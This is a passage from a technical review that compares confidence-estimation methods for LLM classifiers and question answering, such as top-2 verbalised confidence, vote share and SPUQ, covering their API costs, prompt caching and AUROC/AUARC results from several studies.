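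Reasoning lowers the cost of top-2 relative to a plain request because it adds tokens to both. If it added the same number to every prompt, the extra cost of top-2 and of a single stated confidence would shrink by the same proportion. Claude roughly fits this pattern. Its extra cost for a single stated confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.3, and a proportional fall for top-2 would give the measured 1.5. For Qwen, the same calculation gives 1.4, but the measured figure was 1.6, probably because Qwen reasoned for longer when it had to list two guesses.

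Reasoning before each label lowers the relative costs of both methods but raises the total price. Suppose the model in the worked example generates 300 tokens of reasoning before each label. The relative cost of top-2 falls from 1.4 to 1.1, and that of SPUQ falls from 12.2 to 7.4. But a single label with reasoning costs 4.5 times as much as one without, which is more than the price of four runs without reasoning. A user deciding between reasoning and repeated sampling should compare total prices, because the relative costs in the table have different baselines.

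### Prompt caching

With prompt caching, a provider processes the text that several requests begin with only once, and can charge less each time it is reused. On GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store the beginning of a prompt for at least 30 minutes. Each reuse costs a tenth of the normal price on most of these models, and a twentieth on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. At the one-tenth rate, sending the same prompt ten times costs 2.15 times the input price of one request, instead of 10 times.

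The 400-token prompt in the worked example is too short to benefit from prompt caching. OpenAI's minimum for these models is 1,024 tokens. Anthropic's is 512 for its newest models, and it charges full price for shorter prompts without returning an error. Google requires 4,096 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A longer prompt can cost less than a short one. According to OpenAI's formula, lengthening the instructions from 300 tokens to 1,024 lowers the input cost once six requests have used them. A user could fill the extra space with worked examples, but these may change the labels and confidence scores, so the new prompt needs testing.

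The next table gives the price of classifying one text when the instructions have 2,000 tokens and the text still has 100. Prices are multiples of the price of one uncached input token. They use the rates for Claude Haiku 5.5, where storing a token in the cache costs 1.25 times the input price and reusing it costs a tenth of the input price. The caching column assumes that earlier requests have already stored the instructions.

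| Method | No caching | Caching | Relative price, no caching | Relative price, caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 2,125 | 325 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top-2 | 2,285 | 431 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Vote share, four runs | 8,500 | 1,055 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| SPUQ, five paraphrases of the text | 15,400 | 4,600 | 7.2 | 14.2 |
| SPUQ, five new changes at the start of the prompt | 12,750 | 10,950 | 6.0 | 33.7 |

Caching lowers the price of every method, but only repeated sampling falls in relative price. Its four prompts are identical, so both the instructions and the text can come from the cache after the first run. Each SPUQ paraphrase is new, so it is charged at the full input price, and caching doesn't reduce the cost of the output tokens used to write it.

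Changes at the start of the prompt add the most to the cost, because a cached prompt is reusable only up to the first difference. Adding a line break before the instructions means paying full price for everything after it, whereas adding the same line break at the end costs almost nothing extra. A user who wants to vary the instructions can prepare a fixed set of versions, which the provider caches separately. Once all the versions are in the cache, the relative price of SPUQ is 6.0. Changing only the temperature shouldn't affect the cost, since the prompt stays the same.

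Caching and parallel requests partly conflict. On Anthropic's service, a cached prompt becomes available only when the first response begins. If all four runs start at once, none can reuse text cached by another, and the user pays the extra storage charge on each run. The vote share then costs 1,400 units, compared with 1,300 if the user caches only the instructions. Sending one request first and the other three when its reply begins avoids this, but roughly doubles the wait.

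Stored prompts also expire. Anthropic keeps them for five minutes after their last use by default, so a classifier that gets only a few texts an hour would gain little. Heavy traffic can also cause cache misses, because OpenAI stores each prompt on particular machines and may send requests to other machines above about 15 per minute.

### Several answers from one request

Some services can return several answers to a single prompt. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the user pays for the tokens generated in all the answers. The prompt is sent only once, so its tokens should be charged only once. Four labels would then need 400 input tokens and 20 output tokens, for a relative price of 1.2. This is less than the 1.4 for top-2, so repeated sampling could be cheaper on such a service.

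However, OpenAI's newer models reject any request that sets the number of answers, even to one. The option therefore helps mainly with older models, or with open models on the user's own hardware, where the software can process a prompt once and sample from it repeatedly. Merdjanovska and colleagues count the prompt four times, so they overstate the processing that the vote share needs where this option exists.

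SPUQ can't use the option in the same way, because its prompts differ and each needs its own request. The option would still make it cheaper to run each prompt several times, which would help separate the effect of wording from random variation.

### Labelled examples for tuning

SPUQ has more settings to choose than top-k, and choosing them well requires labelled texts. Gao and colleagues used sets of 30 examples, but a user needs only one set. Wang and Zhang reserved 50 examples per dataset for methods that needed tuning.

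The model runs for testing different settings are cheap. Suppose a user tries three kinds of alteration at four temperatures on 30 texts, with five altered prompts per text for each combination. That takes 1,800 runs, plus 30 for the original prompts and 30 paraphrasing requests. With the 400-token prompt and Sonnet 5.5's prices, the total is less than $2. Comparing formulas for combining answers needs no extra runs if the formulas use only the labels, because the user can apply each one to the same replies.

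Labelling the 30 texts costs $15 at 50 cents each, and may cost far more if it takes a specialist. If the classifier is 90% accurate, it will misclassify only about three of them, so one error more or fewer could change which settings look best. Any method, including top-2, needs labelled texts to choose a threshold, but with SPUQ the user should keep the tuning examples separate from those used to test the final scores.

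## Which method ranks higher on text classification

In the most direct comparison available, asking the model once for its two best guesses (top-2) ranked labels better than running the plain prompt four times. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested both methods on four text classification datasets with two models, and top-2 had the higher average AUROC in every setting. They did not test SPUQ, and no published study appears to have compared it with verbalised top-k on the same labelled texts.

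### Top-2 against repeated sampling

The four datasets differ in subject and in number of labels:

- SST-2 has 872 sentences from film reviews, each negative or positive.
- SST-5 has 2,210 such sentences on a five-level scale from "very negative" to "very positive".
- The Yahoo! Answers set has 6,000 question titles to sort into ten topics.
- Amazon ESCI has 8,604 pairs of a search query and a product. The model decides whether the product is an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant.

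Merdjanovska and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning. The vote share and the mean verbalised confidence each came from four runs at temperature 1. Top-2 and the single stated confidence each came from one run at temperature 0.

The table gives AUROC, ECE and AUARC, in that order, averaged over the four datasets. Claude's token probabilities were not available through Bedrock, the Amazon service that supplied the model.

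| Method | Qwen3-32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 | 0.689 / 0.202 / 0.734 | 0.710 / 0.131 / 0.775 | 0.682 / 0.174 / 0.757 | 0.732 / 0.136 / 0.803 |
| Single stated confidence | 0.661 / 0.235 / 0.713 | 0.691 / 0.184 / 0.771 | 0.659 / 0.217 / 0.739 | 0.707 / 0.182 / 0.794 |
| Mean verbalised confidence | 0.678 / 0.238 / 0.734 | 0.705 / 0.187 / 0.790 | 0.688 / 0.221 / 0.768 | 0.719 / 0.183 / 0.807 |
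| Vote share | 0.573 / 0.296 / 0.683 | 0.579 / 0.266 / 0.703 | 0.622 / 0.223 / 0.706 | 0.569 / 0.238 / 0.732 |
| Token probability | 0.623 / 0.283 / 0.723 | – | 0.529 / 0.280 / 0.711 | – |
| Random scores | 0.482 / 0.223 / 0.652 | 0.494 / 0.225 / 0.665 | 0.498 / 0.223 / 0.674 | 0.507 / 0.225 / 0.716 |

Top-2 beat the vote share on all three measures in all four settings. Its AUROC was 0.12 to 0.16 higher in three settings, but only 0.06 higher for Qwen with reasoning on. The vote share did better than usual there, perhaps because the model could reason to different labels in separate runs. Top-2 also used fewer tokens than four runs did.

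Listing a second guess also helped. Top-2's AUROC was 0.02 to 0.03 higher than that of a single stated confidence in every setting, and its ECE was 0.03 to 0.05 lower. These are averages over tasks with two, four, five and ten labels, so they don't show whether a second guess helps when there are only two labels.

Mean verbalised confidence came much closer to top-2. Its AUROC was slightly lower in three settings and slightly higher for Qwen with reasoning on. Its AUARC was higher in three settings, including by 0.015 for Claude with reasoning off. For Qwen with reasoning off, one of the paper's tables lists top-2's AUARC as 0.731 and another lists it as 0.734, while mean verbalised confidence has 0.734 in both. The 0.003 difference is too small to affect the choice of method, but it determines whether mean verbalised confidence ranks first alone or ties with top-2.

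With Qwen and reasoning off, random scores had an ECE of 0.223, lower than every real method except top-2, although they contain no information about which labels are right. The real methods did worse because they were overconfident, while the random scores averaged about 0.5. Even so, 0.223 is surprisingly low, because scores drawn evenly between 0 and 1 should have an ECE of at least 0.25 under the usual ten-bin formula, whatever the classifier's accuracy. The ECE values are therefore best used to compare these methods with each other, not with results from other papers.

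### How tied scores reverse the order

Drawing the accuracy-rejection curve differently between thresholds can make the vote share look like the best method in the same experiment. This choice affects the AUARC figures above because four runs per text give very few thresholds.

For the ten film reviews scored 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60, accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.75 and then 0.80 as the user rejects first the two reviews at 0.60 and then the three at 0.85. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1.00 when the user rejects everything. Stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy constant until the next threshold:

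$$0.2 \times 0.70 + 0.3 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.80 = 0.765$$

Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines, so each stretch counts at the average of its two ends:

$$0.2 \times 0.725 + 0.3 \times 0.775 + 0.5 \times 0.90 \approx 0.828$$

Most of the difference comes from the last part of the line, which rises from 0.80 to 1.00. A user couldn't reliably get that gain by rejecting some of the reviews. The five that remain all score 0.95, so the user could only choose among them at random, and accuracy would stay at 0.80 on average.

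Stepwise interpolation is slightly too strict, because a user can reject tied labels at random to reach a rate between two thresholds. For a large set of reviews in the same proportions, this would give an area of 0.776, still much closer to the stepwise figure than to the linear one.

The distortion grows with the number of predictions tied for the highest confidence. Suppose 90% of a classifier's predictions are unanimous and 75% of those are correct. The line from 0.75 to 1.00 then spans nine-tenths of the plot's width and adds a triangle of area 0.9 × 0.25 / 2, or about 0.11. Moving the threshold cannot achieve any of that extra accuracy.

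Merdjanovska and colleagues found changes of about this size when they calculated AUARC both ways, with reasoning off:

| Method | Qwen, linear | Qwen, stepwise | Claude, linear | Claude, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.814 | 0.703 |
| Single stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| Top-2 | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.795 | 0.775 |
| Mean verbalised confidence | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
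| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 | – | – |

The vote share ranks first under linear interpolation and last under stepwise interpolation, both among the five methods on Qwen and among the four on Claude. Token probabilities, which almost never tie, score the same under either interpolation.

The table also shows why mean verbalised confidence can have a higher AUARC than top-2 despite a lower AUROC. On Claude, both methods have an AUARC of 0.795 under linear interpolation. Stepwise interpolation lowers this by 0.020 for top-2 but by only 0.005 for mean verbalised confidence, which has many more distinct scores. Averaging four runs therefore helps mainly by giving a finer choice of thresholds.

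The vote share's poor result does not depend on the choice of interpolation, though. AUROC counts ties as half, and with reasoning off the vote share had the lowest AUROC of any real method on both models. The example with 90% unanimous predictions shows how this happens. Suppose 40% of the other predictions are correct. Then 94% of all correct labels are unanimous, but so are 79% of the wrong ones. If we divide predictions only into unanimous and non-unanimous, the AUROC is

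$$\frac{1 + 0.94 - 0.79}{2} \approx 0.58$$

This is close to the measured values of 0.573 and 0.579. Most wrong labels tie with correct ones at 1.00, so no threshold can separate them.

Linear interpolation is common in earlier research. Merdjanovska and colleagues found in the published code of several projects that AUARC was calculated with a general-purpose function from the Python library scikit-learn, which joins points with straight lines. The library has dedicated functions for AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, but not for AUARC. Anyone comparing a vote share from a few runs with another method should therefore check how a paper calculated AUARC.

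### Getting more thresholds from one reply

Stated percentages have fewer ties than a four-run vote, but still many. Qwen used eight values on SST-2 (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98), and more than half of its answers were 95. Merdjanovska and colleagues tried asking for a number from 0 to 9, which did not help. Qwen used seven values on SST-2, mostly 8 and 9, and the average AUARC of a single stated confidence rose only from 0.713 to 0.716 for Qwen and from 0.771 to 0.773 for Claude.

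Their remedy uses the probabilities of the digits. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to an 8 in the first position and to other digits in the second. The method, which they call verbalisation logprobs, replaces each written digit with its expected value:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \, P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \, P(\text{units}=d)$$

Suppose a model writes "95" as its confidence for two reviews. For the first, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. Weighting the digits by these probabilities gives a score of 87 + 4, or 91%. For the second, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.95 and 8 with probability 0.05, and the units digit is certainly 5, so the score is 89.5 + 5, or 94.5%. This breaks the tie between the reviews without a second run.

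On SST-2, this turned eight distinct scores into 630. To reach 98% accuracy, the user had to reject 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%. Across the four datasets, AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736, just above that of mean verbalised confidence from four runs. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE stayed almost the same. The new scores mostly kept the old order, with an average rank correlation of 0.89, so the main benefit was again a finer choice of thresholds.

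Top-2 still had a higher AUROC (0.689) and a lower ECE (0.202), and it needs no token probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues applied the weighting only to the single stated confidence. Weighting the digits in a top-2 reply might combine the advantages of both methods, but this has not been tested.

The formula requires a model that writes each digit as a separate token, and it treats the digits as independent. However, the service returns the units digit's probabilities given the tens digit that the model wrote, and these might have been quite different if the model had written 8 as the tens digit. This has little effect on the score, because the tens digit accounts for most of it.

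A bigger obstacle is that many services withhold token probabilities, and those they provide may not be informative. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) studied models that check another system's output and return a verdict. When the reply had to follow JSON, a structured data format, the probability of the verdict was nearly always above 0.999. On three Qwen3.5 models it tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones, with AUROCs of 0.32 to 0.49. These probabilities were for verdicts rather than for the digits in a stated confidence, but if the digits' probabilities were just as extreme, the weighting would return almost the same number that the model wrote.

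### Tasks with up to 151 labels

Ranking scores from text alone is also difficult when there are many labels. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested 11 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The five datasets covered bank customers' requests (77 labels), requests to a general assistant (151 labels), newsgroup topics, five-level film review sentiment, and fact-checking (three labels). The models did not reason before answering.

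Cook and Song compared a single stated confidence, a vote share from ten runs and several scores based on token probabilities. Average AUROC was 0.57 to 0.66 for the methods that use only text and 0.74 to 0.77 for those that score the labels by token probability. The choice of confidence method rarely changed accuracy significantly. They did not use a top-k prompt or alter the prompt between runs.

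The lower range agrees well with the four-dataset comparison, where Qwen with reasoning off had an AUROC of 0.573 for the vote share and 0.661 for a single stated confidence. The vote share may have been at a disadvantage in both studies. Cook and Song drew ten samples instead of four, which allows more distinct scores, but they used a temperature of 0.5, which makes the runs agree more often.

They also tried replacing the percentage with one of five phrases, from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident", which they converted to 20%, 40% and so on up to 100%. This gave the best calibration of the methods they tested, but its ranking was significantly worse than that of the best methods. Choosing the method with the lowest ECE would therefore have given a user scores that were poor at identifying errors.

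The two studies disagree about how well token probabilities perform, with an AUROC of only 0.623 in the four-dataset comparison. One likely reason is that they handled labels with several tokens differently. Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in the label the model wrote. Cook and Song scored every label on the list and converted the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

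Suppose a model gives "very" a probability of 0.98, followed by "positive" at 0.60 or "negative" at 0.40. The probability of "very positive" is 0.98 × 0.60, or 0.59, but averaging the logarithms gives a score of 0.77. The first token raises the score although it doesn't help to decide between "very positive" and "very negative". A user whose service returns token probabilities should therefore compare the probabilities of whole labels before concluding that token probabilities aren't useful.

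### Grades and other ordered labels

Marking students' answers is classification with ordered labels. In *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled five grades per answer, on scales of 0 to 3 or 0 to 4, for 14 questions in subjects including chemistry, earth science and essay writing. They used three kinds of prompt and 14 models, from one with 1.6 billion parameters to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did not test verbalised confidence, so their results help in choosing how to score a set of samples but don't show whether sampling beats top-k.

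Four of the 14 scoring methods used only the grades: the vote share, the entropy of the votes, the number of different grades, and the difference in vote share between the two most common grades. The other ten compared the explanations the model wrote with each grade, for example by counting shared words or checking whether one explanation implied another.

Methods based on the grades ranked highest. Li and colleagues ranked 14 methods from best to worst in each setting and averaged the ranks. On AUROC, entropy had an average rank of 4.71, the vote share 4.82, the gap 5.20 and the number of grades 5.86. The best method that compared explanations averaged 6.97. The top four were in the same order on AUARC. Average ranks don't show how large the differences were, so the vote share may have been almost as good as entropy in practice.

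The gap between the top two labels' vote shares can rank split votes in the opposite order from entropy. When six of ten runs send a message to billing, the gap is 0.20 if the other four all send it to refunds and 0.50 if each sends it to a different department. The larger gap indicates more certainty in the second case, but entropy is also higher there, which indicates less.

In a closer analysis of two public datasets, comparing grades worked better than comparing explanations for the weakest model, Stable LM 2 1.6B, but the reverse was true for the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash. Li and colleagues attribute this to the better quality of Gemini's explanations. Ties may also contribute. If a strong model gives the same grade five times for most answers, the grades can't be used to rank those answers, but small differences between the explanations still can.

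On the proprietary conversation ratings of Bodhwani and colleagues, self-consistency did better than the all-label prompt but worse than two other forms of stated confidence. Self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.687 when the model reflected on its answer before rating it and 0.692 when it argued for and against the answer. Given the doubts about how the study ran self-consistency, these small differences are weak evidence about repeated sampling in general.

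### Choosing labels that must fit together

Repeated sampling did better than stated confidence in a study with a different purpose. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (Pauk and Pacheco, 2025) covers two tasks where several labels have to be consistent with each other. In one, a model had to identify which of five moral foundations, such as care or loyalty, a US politician's tweet expressed, and what role each person or thing in it played. In the other, called coreference, it had to decide whether two phrases in a document referred to the same thing.

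Each possible label received a score, and the scores were used to choose a combination of labels that broke no rules. For instance, a tweet labelled "care" cannot contain someone in a role that belongs to "loyalty". For repeated sampling, a label's score was the share of runs that produced it. For stated confidence, the model rated how likely one label at a time was to be correct, and the score was the average rating over several runs. This isn't top-k confidence, because the model never compared the alternatives in one reply.

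The table gives the F1 score, averaged over the labels, before the rules are applied. F1 measures the quality of the labels themselves, balancing cases where a label is missing against cases where it is wrongly assigned.

| Task | Repeated sampling | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moral foundation | 0.419 | 0.418 |
| Moral role | 0.276 | 0.180 |
| Coreference, general documents | 0.834 | 0.506 |
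| Coreference, biomedical documents | 0.747 | 0.599 |

Sampling ranked higher on three of the four tasks and tied on the other, and it ranked higher on all four once the rules applied. But the comparison favoured sampling, because its prompts contained five worked examples and the stated-confidence prompts contained none. The models in the table also had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and stated confidence is often poor in models of that size.

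F1 also differs from AUROC because it depends on whether the right label gets the highest score for each text, while AUROC compares scores between texts. A method that gave its chosen label a score of 0.6 for every text could have a high F1, but its scores could not be used to identify the labels most likely to be wrong. These results are therefore compatible with top-2's lead over the vote share on AUROC.

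Asking about all the alternatives together would save time. For a tweet with three people or things to label, stated confidence took 179 seconds, compared with 12 for sampling, because the model had to rate each of the 16 roles separately for each person or thing. A top-k prompt would need one request per decision.

Both methods were also biased towards the moral foundation of authority, so running the prompt again did not remove the bias. Pauk and Pacheco got their best results from a third method, which phrased each candidate label as a true/false question and used the probability of "true". However, sampling was slightly better on the general coreference documents.

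### What plain sampling implies about SPUQ

If most texts keep their label through every alteration, SPUQ scores them all 1.00, and the user has as few thresholds to choose from as with the vote share from repeated sampling.

The poor AUROC of the vote share is less direct evidence about SPUQ. Gao and colleagues designed SPUQ to expose errors that plain sampling repeats, but altering the prompt improves the ranking only if it changes wrong labels more often than right ones.

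In the example with 90% unanimous predictions, plain sampling had an AUROC of 0.58. If altered prompts change the label at least once for half of the unanimous errors but only a tenth of the unanimous correct labels, the AUROC rises to 0.73, above the 0.689 that top-2 achieved with Qwen. If they change it for a third of each group, the AUROC falls to 0.55. SPUQ could therefore rank labels better than top-2 or worse than plain sampling, and we can't determine which from the published classification results.

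Perceived confidence scoring is the closest method to SPUQ with results on classification. In *Perceived Confidence Scoring for Data Annotation with Zero-Shot LLMs*, Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) had a model label each text and three altered versions of it. One version switched between active and passive voice, one used synonyms and one used a double negative. A label's score is its weighted share of the four answers, so with equal weights, a label chosen three times out of four scores 0.75.

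Salimian and colleagues tested sentiment, fake news and media bias classification on datasets of 135 to 405 texts. Accuracy improved by 5.0% for Llama-3-8B, 10.5% for Mistral-7B and 9.4% for Gemma-2-9B. They used labelled examples to tune the weights and a separate threshold for each label, while the baseline was the model's plain label, so some of the improvement may come from the tuning. They did not compare the altered texts with repeated runs of the original, nor did they report how well the scores ranked the labels or how well calibrated the scores were.

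It is hard to alter a text without changing its meaning. In one of their examples, "strongly criticized" becomes "didn't weakly criticize", which a reader could take to mean there was no criticism at all.

Some evidence from outside classification suggests that altering the input does not always work better than repeating the same prompt. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) compared agreement across four formats of the same table with agreement across five runs of an unaltered prompt. Both had an AUROC of about 0.74 to 0.75, while a single stated confidence had 0.52. However, changing a table's format alters the input less than paraphrasing a review does, and the stated-confidence prompt did not ask for alternative answers, as a top-k prompt does.

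Some errors also persist when the wording changes, as Ding found with science questions. If text classifiers make many such errors, SPUQ will miss them too. In the example above, if altering the prompt broke the agreement on a tenth of the unanimous correct labels, it would also have to break it on about 40% of the unanimous errors for SPUQ to match top-2's AUROC of 0.689.

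## Which method ranks higher on question answering

In one published study, Wang and Zhang tested both SPUQ and verbalised top-k on the same open-ended questions. SPUQ ranked answers slightly better than a single top-2 reply, with an average AUROC of 0.776 against 0.746. Averaging five top-2 replies did better than either, at 0.820. On multiple-choice questions, which are closer to classification, they tested top-2 but not SPUQ.

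### SPUQ against top-2 on open-ended questions

The study covered 24 black-box methods and four models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. The open-ended questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (where each answer requires combining several facts) and CoQA (where questions form part of a conversation). Each model answered 500 questions from each set, reasoning step by step before each answer, and GPT-5.1 judged whether the answers were correct.

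Wang and Zhang ran SPUQ with four rewritten versions of each question and measured the similarity between answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Gao and colleagues had got their best results by measuring similarity with word overlap.

The table gives averages over the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Semantic entropy and average similarity both use five runs of the unaltered question. Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning and calculates entropy from the share of answers in each group, while average similarity compares the embeddings of every pair of answers. The distribution prompt requires the probabilities of all the listed answers to sum to 1.

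| Method | Answers per question | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single stated confidence | 1 | 0.722 | 0.235 |
| Top-2 | 1 | 0.746 | 0.210 |
| Distribution | 1 | 0.771 | 0.141 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.761 | 0.156 |
| Average similarity | 5 | 0.765 | 0.208 |
| SPUQ | 5 | 0.776 | 0.145 |
| Single stated confidence, averaged | 5 | 0.808 | 0.121 |
| Top-2, averaged | 5 | 0.820 | 0.119 |
| Distribution, averaged | 5 | 0.825 | 0.086 |

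SPUQ outperformed a single top-2 reply by more in calibration than in ranking. But a single distribution reply was about as good as SPUQ on both measures and used a fraction of the compute. The distribution reply had the higher AUROC in seven of the 12 combinations, although its average AUROC was slightly lower.

SPUQ ranked sixth of the 11 sampling methods by AUROC. SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether each sampled answer contradicts the one being scored, ranked first with an AUROC of 0.783.

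The fairest comparison for a user who can generate five answers per question is between SPUQ and the averaged top-2 replies. Top-2 had the higher AUROC in 11 of the 12 combinations, and SPUQ led by only 0.001 in the other. SPUQ also takes more computation, because a model has to write the new versions of each question.

Averaging top-2 replies probably works well because the average also reflects agreement between runs. Wang and Zhang grouped answers with the same meaning, averaged the confidence within each group and kept the group with the highest average. Suppose "Paris" has a confidence of 0.90 in three of five runs and is missing from the other two. Its average is 0.54 if the missing answers count as zero and 0.90 if they are left out. Wang and Zhang suggest that a few inconsistent runs can noticeably lower the averaged score, which is consistent with counting missing answers as zero.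 The averaged score would then resemble the combined score of Del and colleagues, which also did better than agreement alone.

SteerConf had the highest average AUROC on the open-ended questions, at 0.826. It combines agreement and stated confidence under cautious and confident prompts, but combining the two signals doesn't always help. BSDetector weights agreement at 0.7 and the model's rating of its own answer (correct, incorrect or not sure) at 0.3, and its AUROC was 0.776, the same as SPUQ's.

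### Differences between models and datasets

The next table gives AUROC for a single top-2 reply, SPUQ and five averaged top-2 replies, in that order.

| Model | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.741 / 0.836 / 0.843 | 0.737 / 0.762 / 0.834 | 0.752 / 0.705 / 0.756 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.688 / 0.845 / 0.844 | 0.707 / 0.802 / 0.861 | 0.670 / 0.728 / 0.744 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.779 / 0.747 / 0.786 | 0.799 / 0.812 / 0.861 | 0.692 / 0.765 / 0.815 |
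| GPT-5-mini | 0.798 / 0.786 / 0.845 | 0.832 / 0.807 / 0.826 | 0.761 / 0.716 / 0.823 |

SPUQ beat a single top-2 reply in seven of the 12 combinations. It did so in all three with Qwen3-30B, by an average of 0.103, and in none with GPT-5-mini. Without Qwen3-30B, the two methods are almost level, at 0.770 for SPUQ and 0.766 for top-2. SPUQ's overall lead therefore comes mostly from Qwen3-30B, whose top-2 scores ranked answers poorly.

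Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini may vary its wording more while keeping the same meaning, which would make agreement harder to measure. Wording can't be the only cause, because GPT-5-mini also had the lowest AUROC for semantic entropy on multiple-choice questions, where the model chooses from fixed options.

Comparing SPUQ with average similarity shows roughly what altering the question contributes. Both methods compare embeddings of five answers, but SPUQ compares each answer only with the original one and may have used a different temperature. SPUQ had the higher AUROC with all four models on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, by an average of 0.038 on TriviaQA and 0.022 on HotpotQA. On CoQA it had the lower AUROC with all four models, by an average of 0.029. A conversational question such as "Who went with her?" depends on what came before, so rewriting it may be more likely to change its meaning.

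If rewriting does explain the result on CoQA, it could also cause problems in classification, because a short customer message can depend just as heavily on its context. Rewording the instructions instead would leave the message intact.

Calibration depended strongly on the model's accuracy. SPUQ had a lower ECE than a single top-2 reply in eight of the 12 combinations. For Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, where it answered about a quarter of the questions correctly, ECE was 0.341 with SPUQ and 0.590 with top-2. The four exceptions were DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on TriviaQA and CoQA, where accuracy with top-2 was between 88% and 93%.

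With GPT-5-mini on CoQA, a single top-2 reply had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.071 for SPUQ. Averaging five top-2 replies improved the AUROC from 0.761 to 0.823 but raised the ECE to 0.169, because disagreement between replies pushed the confidence scores below the model's high accuracy. A sentiment classifier with 90% accuracy may behave similarly, so a user who averages several replies will probably need to rescale the scores.

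### Multiple-choice questions

Wang and Zhang used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and ran only one of their 11 sampling methods on it, semantic entropy. They did not run SPUQ, which they list as a method for open-ended questions only, although exact matching would work for comparing multiple-choice answers and Gao and colleagues had used SPUQ on yes/no questions.

Each cell in the table gives AUROC and then ECE.

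| Model | Top-2, one run | Distribution, one run | Top-2, five runs | Semantic entropy, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.756 / 0.249 | 0.734 / 0.194 | 0.825 / 0.167 | 0.696 / 0.204 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.833 / 0.167 | 0.771 / 0.032 | 0.868 / 0.135 | 0.710 / 0.174 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.848 / 0.131 | 0.856 / 0.055 | 0.864 / 0.070 | 0.703 / 0.127 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.765 / 0.076 | 0.817 / 0.077 | 0.835 / 0.052 | 0.659 / 0.159 |
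| Average | 0.800 / 0.156 | 0.795 / 0.089 | 0.848 / 0.106 | 0.692 / 0.166 |

On multiple-choice questions, a single top-2 reply ranked answers better than semantic entropy with every model, by an average of 0.108. Semantic entropy was ahead by 0.015 on open-ended questions. The multiple-choice result resembles the one on text classification, where top-2's AUROC was 0.06 to 0.16 higher than that of the vote share.

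This reversal may be due to the dataset or the fixed options, since both changed. TruthfulQA's questions are designed to elicit popular mistakes, which a model may repeat on every run. Tian and colleagues used the open-ended version and also found top-4 well ahead of sampling with GPT-4, although the two methods were nearly level on trivia and school science. TruthfulQA therefore seems hard for sampling even without fixed options.

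SPUQ might do better than semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, since it is designed to expose repeated errors. But its AUROC would have to be 0.108 higher than semantic entropy's to match a single top-2 reply. On open-ended questions, SPUQ's largest gain over average similarity in any combination was 0.068.

The two methods with the highest AUROCs make fuller use of the options. T3 has the model write an argument for every option, then puts all the arguments into a top-k prompt. It had an AUROC of 0.858 and an ECE of 0.134. UF multiplies a score for agreement between runs by a score for how firmly the model sticks to an option. It measures the second score by replacing the chosen option with "all other options are wrong" and checking what the model chooses next. UF had an AUROC of 0.856 and an ECE of 0.120.

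Neither was much better than averaging five top-2 replies, which reached 0.848. T3 also reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy to 66%, from 80% with a single top-2 reply, possibly because arguments for wrong options misled the model. T3 needs two arguments to classify a film review but ten to route a message to one of ten departments.

### What changes when answers become labels

Most of the sampling methods in the study differ in how they measure similarity between free-text answers. A good measure should treat "Jane Austen" and "Austen" as the same answer but distinguish two long answers that disagree on one date. Classification labels either match or don't, so much of this measurement is unnecessary. Comparing embeddings could even make the uncertainty estimates worse, because "positive" and "negative" appear in similar contexts and may have similar embeddings.

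If we replace the similarity measures with exact matching, several of the methods become familiar ones. Let $n_y$ be the number of runs that return label $y$, out of $n$. Average similarity becomes the share of pairs that agree:

$$\frac{\sum_y n_y(n_y-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Semantic entropy becomes the entropy of the votes. Another method, EigV, treats the answers as a network and calculates a score from the connections between them. With exact matching, this score is the number of different labels. The table shows these measures for five runs and two labels.

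| Votes | Vote share | Pairs that agree | Entropy | Different labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 2 |

The first three measures rank texts identically, and the number of distinct labels is the same for a 4 to 1 split as for a 3 to 2 split. With two labels, a more elaborate sampling method therefore has no advantage unless it also uses the model's explanations.

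SPUQ loses detail in the same way when the answers are labels. With four altered prompts and equal weights, it can produce only five different scores. On open-ended questions, its similarity scores could take almost any value, so few answers would have tied.

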